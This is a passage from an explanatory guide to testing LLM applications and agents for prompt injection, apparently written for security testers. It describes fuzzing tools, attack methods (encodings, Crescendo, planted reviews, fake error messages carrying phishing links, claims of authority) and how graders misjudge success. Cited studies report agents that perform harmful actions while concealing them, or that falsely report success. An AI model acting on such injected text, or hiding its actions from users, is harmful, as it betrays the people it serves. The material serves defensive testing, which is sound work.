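CodeWall sells the agent, so its account is also an advertisement. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. CodeWall had reported that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent reached only the files' names. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*,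 points out that CodeWall never published the exact attack strings, so outsiders can't check the row counts or every step. The scale of the exposure is therefore less certain than the general type of flaw, which is well supported.

Price argues that McKinsey's public disclosure policy amounted to permission for the test. A firm with no CodeWall contract might have disagreed. A tester hired by the shop should get the scope in writing.

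### When the model is in the way

Some web flaws lie behind the model, and a scanner can reach them only through it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually passes an attack on to a familiar kind of flaw rather than creating a new kind. They cite a shop chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed, without checking who owned the order. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

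A scanner could easily test that lookup if the lookup had its own URL. Through the chat, the scanner has to get the model to make the call and then recognise another person's address in a conversational reply. Cross-site scripting is hard to test for the same reason. The page may run any script it receives, but a script sent as a chat message reaches the page only if the model repeats it. In one attack on DeepSeek's chatbot, the attacker encoded the script and asked the model to decode it. A scanner that sends the script in its usual form might get a refusal and record the page as safe.

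Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant with a deliberate SSRF flaw, to measure how much an attack's success depends on the model. The assistant's only tool fetches any web address the model supplies, including administrative pages that only the server can open. In April 2026, they tried four direct attacks, ten times each, with each of seven models in the same application. All 40 attempts worked with Llama 3.3 70B, and none did with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-oss 120B made an unauthorised change, such as deleting a user, in all ten attempts, but never disclosed the user records.

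The attempts in each set of ten took place in one conversation, so they weren't independent, and Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the same prompt was repeated. But the gap between 40 and zero is too wide for that to explain. A clean scan may therefore only mean that the shop currently uses a cautious model, and the flaw will still be there if the shop switches to a cheaper one. A tester who can call the fetching tool directly, without the model, can find out whether the flaw exists with one or two requests.

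One of the four attacks was blind, meaning that the administrative page carried out the command but returned an empty response, so the assistant had no evidence of the attack to report. The researchers could tell that the attack had worked only by reading the server's log, which an outside scanner can't see.

Permissions that exist only in a prompt are another problem. When the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to TicketOracle's system prompt, every direct attack failed. They then planted a concert review claiming that the list had been extended, and waited for an ordinary user to ask about the concert. Adding the list to the prompt increased the number of times Llama acted on the review's claim from six in ten to ten in ten, but reduced GPT-oss's from five to zero. No fixed rule about the prompt's wording would have predicted both results.

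The planted review also had to enter the system in one place and take effect later in another. Scanners can handle some delayed effects, such as a stored script. But Burp's audit is designed to repeat one request efficiently, whereas in a chat the earlier messages may be part of the attack. An attacker might use three messages to establish that the kettle was a gift before asking for the refund to go to a different card. If the attack succeeds, the reply contains no error, only a refund confirmation whose wording varies each time.

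### Scanners with LLM checks

Scanner makers have responded by adding checks for language models. Invicti's *LLM-based app vulnerability testing* lists seven: prompt injection, system prompt leakage, command injection, SSRF, unsafe handling of the model's output, exposed tools, and identification of the model. The scanner searches the site's JavaScript and API for signs of a chatbot, starts a conversation to confirm that a model is answering, then sends its prepared prompts and analyses the replies.

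Invicti also uses callbacks for two of the seven, command injection and SSRF. This helps with a language model, which can make up convincing output for a command it never ran but can't make up a connection to Invicti's server. But if the shop's assistant is supposed to open links that customers send, a callback shows only that the feature works. The tester still has to find out whether the assistant will open internal addresses.

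The other five checks depend on the reply or on how the page displays it. Invicti reports prompt injection when the model departs from its intended task, and some of its prompts ask for a specific fact to see whether the model complies. Escape's scanner sends eight fixed variants and confirms an injection when the model repeats a unique string, much like Burp's prompt fuzzer. Neither a departure from the task nor a repeated string shows that the assistant paid a refund. According to Rapid7's *Scan LLMs for Vulnerabilities*, the company's scanner uses a language model to analyse the replies.

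These products can also miss the chatbot altogether. Invicti warns that a scan with no findings may mean the scanner never reached the model, for instance because the chat window opens only after a login or a click. Invicti's *LLM scan verification* tells users to check the activity log for a message that the scanner detected a chatbot, and to try a few prompts by hand. Escape attacks only endpoints that appeared in live traffic, so it doesn't test an endpoint that is in the site's code but that the crawl never used. Rapid7 users who upload an API description have to tag the chat endpoints themselves.

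Coverage varies even among one company's products. One version of Invicti's documentation describes multi-turn conversations and prompts that adapt to the replies, while the version for its AppSec Core package describes predefined prompts. These are the makers' descriptions of their own products, and Invicti's pages give no detection rates. A buyer could roughly estimate a detection rate by running the scanner against a practice application with known flaws and repeating the test with a different model behind the application.

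Another approach is to have a language model operate the traditional scanner. In August 2026 ZAP (2026) described an add-on that lets a model start crawls and active scans from a chat window. A model can read a page for its meaning, which PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* identifies as the main thing traditional scanners lack. But both sources warn that text on the tested site can then hijack the scanner. In the shop, a comment under the article on damaged goods could redirect the tester's tool to a different target.

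## How does automated fuzzing of a language model work?

Prompt fuzzing automatically sends a model many generated or altered prompts to find ones that cause a failure. One run can involve thousands of prompts, while the chatbot checks in a web scanner send only a few prepared ones, eight in Escape's case.

The term "fuzzing" comes from an older way of testing ordinary programs. A classic fuzzer repeatedly takes a valid input, such as an image file, changes some of its bytes at random, and opens the result in the program under test. It doesn't need a description of what the program should do with each file, because a crash is a failure whatever the file contains. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts as starting points for further changes.

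A shop's chatbot doesn't crash when it grants a fraudulent refund. It writes a polite sentence that looks much like a refusal. The same model code runs whether or not an attack works, so tracking the code doesn't show when a prompt is getting close. The tool has to read the replies and decide whether an attack worked, and that step is unreliable. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four such tools and found misclassification rates of up to 37%.

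### The fuzzing loop

Suppose the tester's objective is to find out whether a customer can get a refund for an undamaged kettle. A generator writes a prompt for this objective, perhaps one in which the customer claims a manager approved an exception. The tool may alter the prompt, for example by translating it into French, and then sends it through the connection the tester has already set up. The target, here the shop's assistant, replies, and a grader marks the reply as a success or a failure.

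Simple tools then move on to the next stored prompt. Adaptive tools send the failed prompt, the reply and sometimes the grader's explanation back to the generator, which uses them to write the next attempt. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, Promptfoo repeats this loop until it detects a vulnerability or reaches a limit on attempts. The program requests its attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, which would be a problem on the locked-down client machines that Walton described.

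The tool can also deliver an attack through channels other than the chat window. In Microsoft's example, the attack writes to a storage account that a second target reads later. In the shop, the tool could post a comment under the article on damaged goods and then send the assistant an ordinary question about that topic.

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all follow this loop, but they name its parts differently. "Generator" is especially confusing, because in garak it means the connection to the application under test.

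| Part of the loop | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the attack | probe | dataset | plugin |
| Alters it | buff | converter | strategy |
| Connects to the application | generator | target | target |
| Judges the reply | detector | scorer | grader |
| Adapts to earlier replies | some probes | multi-turn attack | strategy |

### Stored prompts

The least adaptive method sends the model a fixed list of prompts. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 probes, each aimed at one weakness, such as leaked training data or hidden instructions in a document. Some probes adapt to the target's replies, but many of the classic ones send stored prompts. The current version of garak as of December 2026 is 0.18.0.

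By default, garak runs every active probe. Each probe specifies suitable detectors, so a probe for leaked system prompts isn't paired with a detector for insults. garak sends each prompt five times because the replies vary, and reports how many replies passed. A result of 840/840 would normally mean that all five replies to each of 168 prompts passed. A separate hit log lists the attacks that succeeded.

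A fixed list takes little effort to run, and the shop can use the same one before and after a repair. But the people who train models can also read a public list, and old attacks become less effective. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried the stock attack that comes with AgentDojo, a research test bed of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office agents. It worked in 10.4% of scenarios with the open model Qwen3.6-35B and in 4.1% of a smaller sample with Claude Haiku 5.5. Earlier researchers had reported 30.7% with the older GPT-4o-mini, in a different setup. A fixed list also contains nothing about the shop's refund policy.

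It is also hard to tell whether an attack made any difference. If the assistant refunds undamaged kettles to anyone who asks, getting a refund with an adversarial prompt is not evidence of a prompt injection weakness. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that tests what the model will do when asked plainly. The feature also separates an attack's technique from its intent, which is the behaviour the attacker wants. For example, one technique is a role-play about a late relative who used to recite the desired information at bedtime. garak can combine this technique with many intents and report the results as a grid, which shows whether the technique works in general or only for one kind of request.

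### Encodings, translations and other alterations

Rules can turn each stored prompt into many variants. Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain letters and digits, turns "refund" into "cmVmdW5k", and ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns it into "ershaq". A filter that looks for the word "refund" will miss both, but a capable model may still be able to read them. Other rules swap letters for similar-looking ones, or turn the text into Morse code, an image or speech.

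Encoded attacks depend on the target being able to decode the text. In an old example in garak's documentation, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to them than an earlier, weaker model, which was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. That may be because the weaker model couldn't decode the rest. A failed Base64 attack can therefore mean either that the model resisted it or that it couldn't decode the text.

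Promptfoo separates the content of an attack from its form. A plugin generates prompts aimed at one type of weakness, and a strategy determines how to deliver them. For the shop, a tester could adapt an example custom plugin from Promptfoo's documentation that generates prompts seeking a refund, store credit or an exception to the policy. The plugin file contains instructions for the model that writes the prompts and for the model that grades the replies. If the plugin generates 20 prompts and the tester applies ten simple strategies to each, the run has 200 altered prompts.

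Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* roughly estimates that the attack success rate rises by 20 to 30% with Base64, 60 to 80% with a strategy that rewrites prompts using feedback, and 70 to 90% with several conversational strategies. The order is plausible, but the page doesn't specify which targets the figures come from or whether they are percentage points, so they are a poor basis for a tester's budget. According to the page, static alterations are also easy to detect, and model developers have often patched against them.

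Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, whose models its users test. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI by November. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that it would remain open source. Version 0.125.1, from October, still has the permissive MIT licence, and the community edition is free up to 10,000 probes a month. OpenAI also sells a managed red-teaming service to large companies. Nothing in these sources suggests that Promptfoo tests OpenAI's models less strictly, but a buyer comparing models from different companies could reasonably run a second tool.

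PyRIT's converters do the same work as Promptfoo's simpler strategies, and a tester can stack them, for example by translating a prompt and then putting the translation in a Word document. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes three ways to use version 1.2.1, the current version in early December 2026: a command-line scanner for repeatable runs, a Python framework for building new attacks, and CoPyRIT, a browser interface where a person can explore a system and review results.

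### Search from feedback

A rule for altering prompts produces the same text regardless of how the target replies. In a search, an attacking model uses the target's replies to write the next prompt, as in Walton's LLMHaxor. For example, if the target says that refunds require a photograph of the damage, the next prompt can claim that the customer has already sent one.

The simplest search repeatedly improves a single prompt. A tree search starts several lines of attack at once. The attacking model writes a few variations of each prompt, a grader scores the results, and the tool drops the weak branches and expands the strong ones. This makes the tool less likely to use all its attempts on one poor approach. Crescendo, which both PyRIT and Promptfoo offer, spreads the attack over a conversation. It might begin with harmless questions about the returns policy and move towards the refund one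 step at a time, going back to try another route when the assistant refuses.

Genetic search keeps a population of prompts. The tool scores them, discards the worst, and creates new ones by altering or combining the best. *REPRO* (2026) tested an attacker of this type that builds its population from a single starting attack. In the median case, one of the initial prompts worked and no evolution was needed, but the longest search took 266 rounds. Evolution therefore probably helps mainly in the minority of hard cases, and a tester who pays for every message should try the initial prompts before paying for a search.

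Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. Developers reward the model for successful attacks and adjust its internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to write similar attacks. OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red to harden its own models against prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release.

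According to Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Against Agent*, this training often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and the resulting attacker often does poorly against a different model. Ordinary search needs no training, but it starts from scratch on every new case. Their tool, PIMiner, is a compromise between the two. After each batch of attacks, a model records what worked and what failed in a library of strategy files, and later attacks start from the most relevant files. With around ten attempts per case, PIMiner succeeded in 16 of 21 test scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 of 21 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are now old, and the number of scenarios is small.

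### Four tools on the same applications

Even an adaptive tool may find much less in a complete application than these figures suggest. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode, but not garak. Dreadnode is a commercial tool that can have an AI agent carry out the attacks. The targets were ten open-source applications, including a web shop, a banking assistant and an email assistant, with 46 attack scenarios in total. Each tool tried each scenario three times, with up to ten turns for a direct attack but only one planted text for an indirect attack. A program checked the application's records to decide whether an attack had succeeded, so a reply that only sounded compliant didn't count.

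PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs, or 25.4%, and DeepTeam succeeded in 29. These counts include partial successes, such as leaking one of several secrets. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15 scenarios at least once, Promptfoo 14 and DeepTeam 12.

The tools mostly broke the same scenarios. Of the 18 scenarios broken in total, 12 were broken by all four tools, two by two tools and four by only one. In each of those last four, the tool succeeded in only one of three runs. The apparent benefit of a second tool may therefore be partly luck, and running the first tool again might have found some of the same flaws. The results may also overlap because Zhou and colleagues used GPT models as the attacker throughout. They chose GPT because some newer models may refuse to write attacks.

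No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving banking, the smart home or server administration, and none got the web shop's agent to issue an unauthorised refund in 12 attempts. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a result doesn't show the agent is secure, because the tools may not have attacked it well enough. The scores also apply only to the configurations tested, in which eight applications used GPT-4.1 mini and the other two used Claude Haiku 4.5.

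### How many tries are enough?

If an attack has a chance p of working on each try, it has a chance 1−p of failing. When the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another, the chance that n tries all fail is (1−p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a prompt gets a wrongful refund 2% of the time. A tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal. After 35 tries the chance of seeing at least one refund is about 50%, and it takes 149 tries to reach 95%.

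When all n tries fail, p may still be above zero, and the same formula gives a 95% upper bound on it. If p were higher than this bound, all n tries would fail less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance of n failures, (1−p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

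| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 2% | Upper bound on p if every try failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 35 | 51% | 8% |
| 149 | 95% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

By default, garak tries each prompt five times. Even if all five attempts fail, the attack could therefore still work almost half the time. To lower the upper bound on its success rate to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even that might not reassure a shop whose attackers can send messages all year.

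If the 12 failed attempts to get a refund in Zhou and colleagues' web shop were independent and had the same chance of success, the upper bound on that chance is 22%. That assumption is generous because the tools wrote different prompts. The bound also doesn't cover prompts that none of the tools would have written.

### Why similar prompts are not independent tries

Sending the same prompt again in a new conversation is close to an independent try, because the model samples a new response each time, but the result applies only to that prompt. Using different prompts broadens the test but can make the formula badly misleading.

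If 149 prompts all claim a manager's approval in different words, and the model's training covers that trick, all 149 will probably fail. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 2% chance that the shop's assistant falls for such claims at all, and that if it does, every version works. The chance of at least one success after 149 prompts is then still 2%, instead of the 95% in the table. The 200 altered refund prompts from the Promptfoo example have the same weakness, since they contain only 20 underlying requests.

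Scenarios also differ greatly in difficulty, so an average success rate may describe none of them. The four tools in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 24% of their runs overall. With 12 runs per scenario, they broke seven of the 46 scenarios every time and 28 not at all. If every run had had an independent 24% chance of success, fewer than two scenarios would have remained unbroken. More runs would have added nothing in the seven scenarios that were always broken, and might have added little in many of the 28.

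A strong attacker runs into the same limit. Damianakis and Psounis tested Climbing the Hill (CtH), an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 42.6% chance of success in every scenario, five attempts would have broken 94%. Instead, CtH had broken 84.1% after 41 attempts and only 87.4% after 100.

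Feedback complicates the calculation further, because a search is meant to make each attempt better than the last. A tester can still report the share of scenarios broken within a stated number of attempts, as Damianakis and Psounis do, but shouldn't use that share as p in the formula.

### Many successes from one technique

A high attack success rate can come from a single trick. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts get a wrongful refund from the shop, all by claiming that a manager approved it. The developer changes the model's instructions to reject such claims, the tester sends the same prompts again, and the rate drops to zero. A request framed as a scene in a play might still work, but nobody has tried one.

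Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make other attacks more effective. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks based on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but withstood one restricted to faking new conversation turns in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

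Their own tool, AutoPI, searches for variety on purpose. It works from PIAtlas, a classification that the same two researchers published earlier. PIAtlas sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes cover changes to:

- how the text presents itself as an instruction
- where it seems to come from
- how readable it is
- what reason it gives to comply
- what situation it describes
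- what form of answer it demands

The classes contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, such as a fake error message.

For each scenario, AutoPI can start with a stock attack. It then asks a model to write one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If these fail, it writes up to three new versions of each, keeping the sub-technique but changing the approach. A judging model reads the record of each failure and explains what went wrong, for instance that the agent treated the text as data, but doesn't suggest a fix. AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario and by default stops at the first success.

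In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on its seventh attempt with a fake error message in the article. The message said that the summary was blocked and offered the link as a fallback.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with CtH, PIMiner and another adaptive tool, AutoDojo, on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. AutoPI's full run was missing three scenarios, and AutoDojo has no overall success rate because it doesn't support the office suite. The success rates below are the share of scenarios in which an attack on Qwen3.6-35B succeeded, with equal computation for each tool, including the computation used to train the attacker. The technique counts come from runs in which the rival tools had more attempts.

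| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock attack, one try | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock attack only | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | no overall figure | 21 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI also broke more scenarios, but with fewer techniques, when it only rewrote the stock attack instead of running its full search. One reliable attack is enough for a tester who has to prove that a wrongful refund is possible, but a developer who wants to know what to repair needs to see a variety of attacks.

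AutoPI's lead in variety is partly due to the scoring, because AutoPI searches by the same classification that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it. They tried to limit this problem by having another model label every successful injection without being told which tool wrote it. When they compared 98 successes from each tool, AutoPI had a smaller lead, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH. A measure of variety that didn't use the classification gave mixed results. On a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, PIMiner and CtH showed more techniques than AutoPI in samples of equal size, partly because they combined several in each injection. AutoPI also missed three techniques that worked for the other tools, including emotional appeals. The evidence that a deliberate sweep finds neglected techniques is therefore good, but the ranking of the tools is less certain.

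The attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5. Of 97 scenarios, AutoPI's full search broke six, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and the stock attack alone broke four. The paper's abstract reports a success rate for AutoPI on this model that is 20 to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios.

Finally, Damianakis and Psounis took one successful injection from each scenario that AutoPI had broken and replayed it against agents with added defences that put rules around the model. In the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again, depending on the defence. The injections weren't adapted to the defences, so a fresh search might have done better. Promptfoo's `retry` strategy, which adds previously failed tests to the next run, has the same limitation. It can show that a repair stopped the old prompts, but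 the tester needs new ones to find out whether the repair stopped the technique.

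## How is a reported success checked?

A fuzzing run produces a list of attempts that the tool marked as successful. Some of those marks will be wrong, and how many depends on what the tool checked. In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether a test succeeded. A classic fuzzer's oracle is a crash. For the shop's assistant, the oracle could be anything from an entry in the payment records to a grader's opinion of the reply.

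### From payment records to opinions

If a tester reports that the assistant paid a wrongful refund, the best evidence is a change in the order record. The tester checks order 1042 before and after sending the prompt. A server log is nearly as good, provided it shows that `issue_refund` finished and not only that the model generated the call.

A tester still has to interpret the record. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which people attacked AI agents. One task was to make a sales agent knowingly sell insulin at ten times the legal price. A contestant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated, and it made the sale. The automated judges counted this as a success, although the agent had been fooled and hadn't knowingly broken the rule. In the shop, a refund to a lying customer is a loss whether or not the assistant was fooled,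 but the tester has to know that the customer lied. If Dana's kettle really was cracked, the same entry records a correct refund.

An outside callback, a method web scanners also use, proves that something contacted the tester's server. If the request contains text from a staff page, it also proves that the text leaked. The tester should use a different address for each attempt to tell which prompt caused the connection.

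A **planted secret** is an unguessable string, such as HERON-48213, that the tester puts in a page meant for staff. If the assistant shows the string to Dana, the application must have read that page or a copy of it. If the string doesn't appear, the tester learns much less, because the assistant may have summarised the page without including the string.

A **matched phrase** shows only that the model obeyed, and checking for refusal words is an even weaker test. *TRAP* (2026) compared the success rules that come with several attack tools and found that a rule based on refusal keywords was more permissive than graders with a written rubric, which required a more complete answer. Several of the rubric graders also gave the lowest rating to any output the program couldn't parse, so a formatting error counted as a failed attack. Two tools can therefore report different success rates for the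 same replies.

A **grader's verdict** ranks last as evidence for a security claim, because the grader usually has only the conversation to judge from. But it can distinguish a refusal from a confirmation in Spanish or English, so a good grader probably works better than a generic keyword list.

### NVISO's fifteen cases

In February 2026, NVISO described its test of the demonstration chatbot whose permissions existed only in the prompt. The chatbot's three tools, for weather, documents and email, returned mock data instead of contacting real services.

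Tanguy Snoeck of NVISO attacked a chatbot with three Promptfoo plugins for access control, covering forbidden functions, forbidden records and breaches of a user's role. Promptfoo reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the cases. Snoeck reviewed the results by hand and found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%, or 13 of 15 cases.

Snoeck then repeated the test with an iterative strategy, which rewrites prompts that fail. After manual correction for false alarms and missed breaks, the chatbot passed 11 of 15 cases (73.3%). NVISO calls this a 10% increase in breaks, but breaks rose from two to four, or 13 percentage points. If the strategy had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about two times in three, treating the cases as independent. The first run is just as uninformative about the grader, which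 caught one of the two breaks. A grader that catches most breaks could easily get that result, and so could one that misses most of them.

NVISO prints one break in full. The prompt asked for the prices and discount tiers in a spreadsheet of airline contract rates. The reply introduced what followed as the content of that file, but listed general procedures for booking trips and gave no prices. According to the grader's justification, the output claimed to have retrieved real content.

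That claim doesn't prove the attack worked, because the model may have invented this text without calling the document tool, in which case no document leaked. If the tool did return the text, the user got past the permission rule. A log of tool calls or a secret planted in the mock document would show which happened, but NVISO's account mentions neither.

### When the reply and the record disagree

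In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 117 dangerous instructions to OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a computer. They used six models and repeated each test three times. After each conversation, one part of their system inspected the computer, for example to see whether the firewall was off. A separate grader read only the instruction and the agent's final reply.

In 4.6 to 6.0% of cases, depending on the model, the reply reported success but the computer hadn't changed. In another 2.9 to 4.8%, the agent had carried out the operation but the grader marked the reply as a failure. Zhang and colleagues describe this second group as refusals, but under their rules it also includes replies that agreed without confirming the result.

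Some of the disagreement probably comes from errors. Students checked 351 cases by hand, and the researchers settled any disputes. The grader that read replies was wrong in 4.0% of cases, and the inspection of the computer, which was more accurate, was wrong in 2.0%. A mistake by either method can create a disagreement, so together their errors could account for more than half of the total disagreement of 8 to 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the inspection's error rate is too small to explain the total, but that rate doesn't include the grader's errors.

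An attacker can also deliberately make the reply misleading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. A successful attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary, and gave the user an otherwise normal list of urgent messages. A program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios. A tester who graded only the final replies would have recorded many of the successful attacks as failures.

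### Why most alarms can be false

In that competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. When successes are this rare, even an accurate grader can report more false successes than real ones.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts to get a wrongful refund and 1% succeed. The grader is right 95% of the time, both when an attack works and when it fails. It flags 95 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 failures. The tester receives 590 flagged attempts, of which 95, or about 16%, are real successes.

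The table shows how this share depends on the true success rate and on how often the grader flags a failed attempt. In every case, the grader catches 95% of real successes.

| Attempts that really succeed | Alarms that are real, if 5% of failures are flagged | Alarms that are real, if 1% of failures are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 8.5% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

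The false alarms also inflate the attack success rate. In the example, the tool would report 5.9% instead of 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 that reverses the error:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real successes that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures it flags. In the example, (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%.

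To use the formula, the tester needs people to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the grader's. A small sample isn't enough when successes are rare. If the tester in the example had measured a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the corrected success rate would be 2.1%. With 6%, it would be slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which 95 of the 590 alarms are real.

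Grading errors are a bigger problem for tools that stop at the first success. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one false success. The tool then records a successful attack and stops testing that scenario.

### How well do graders agree with people?

Published results for automated graders range from excellent to useless. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as graders on 534 examples labelled by one person. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. But only 34 of the examples were jailbreaks, and the data contained similar numbers of good and bad replies. If only 1% of attacks succeeded, a grader that was right 96%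 of the time on both kinds of reply would still report more false successes than real ones.

Graders also do much worse on some material. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations from multi-turn jailbreak attacks. Against their labels, the best of three graders scored 0.86. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.66, although it had passed Biskupski and Kleber's first round, which required more than 0.9. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, so a grader's score in one setting is a poor guide to its score in another.

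The grader used in *ATTCK-R* marked about 12% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 15% of real successes. The paper estimates that this shifts the attack success rate by around 2.5 percentage points. The error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. If 1% of attacks worked, the measured rate would be almost 13%.

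*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. This figure follows the paper's counts, as the percentages printed beside them are swapped. Four other automated judges then graded a selection of the replies, half harmful and half harmless, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

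This result doesn't show that graders in general do no better than chance. The sample left out the replies that the first judge had labelled safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to grade, and the four judges were older models specialised in detecting harm. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests too, specialised models did worse on average than a general-purpose model of similar size. But flagged replies are the ones a tester has to sort through, so the result is still a good reason to be cautious about a judge's flags.

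The same study shows that a bad grader can change which attack looks best. One method, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt and keeps the reply that a grader rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each scenario instead of stopping at the first.

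Graders also make mistakes in the other direction. *ADVERSA* (2026) warns that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may score attacks too conservatively. Some models refuse to grade harmful material at all. Some replies are hard for anyone to classify. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Interviewees described replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and bomb-making instructions too inaccurate to be dangerous.

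Adding graders or a second review doesn't reliably improve accuracy. When Biskupski and Kleber asked a model to review its own first verdict, accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. The agent competition used a majority vote of three models for many tasks, and some bad entries still passed. In one task, contestants had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One contestant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judging accepted that as French.

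Most of this evidence concerns harmful content rather than security. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that model-based scoring works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity. They say only subject experts can assess those accurately, and Microsoft's red team has used such experts in several operations. They give no error rates. Today's models have far more security knowledge, so experts are probably no longer the only accurate graders. But general security knowledge doesn't include the shop's rules about who may have a refund.

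### From alarms to findings

Automation has made this checking a larger part of the job. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a Dreadnode agent that ran 674 attacks in about three hours under one operator. The article warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security, and that some findings may be "scorer artifacts". One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had run a competition with over two million chats, far too many for people to read. People can still check the results that are flagged.

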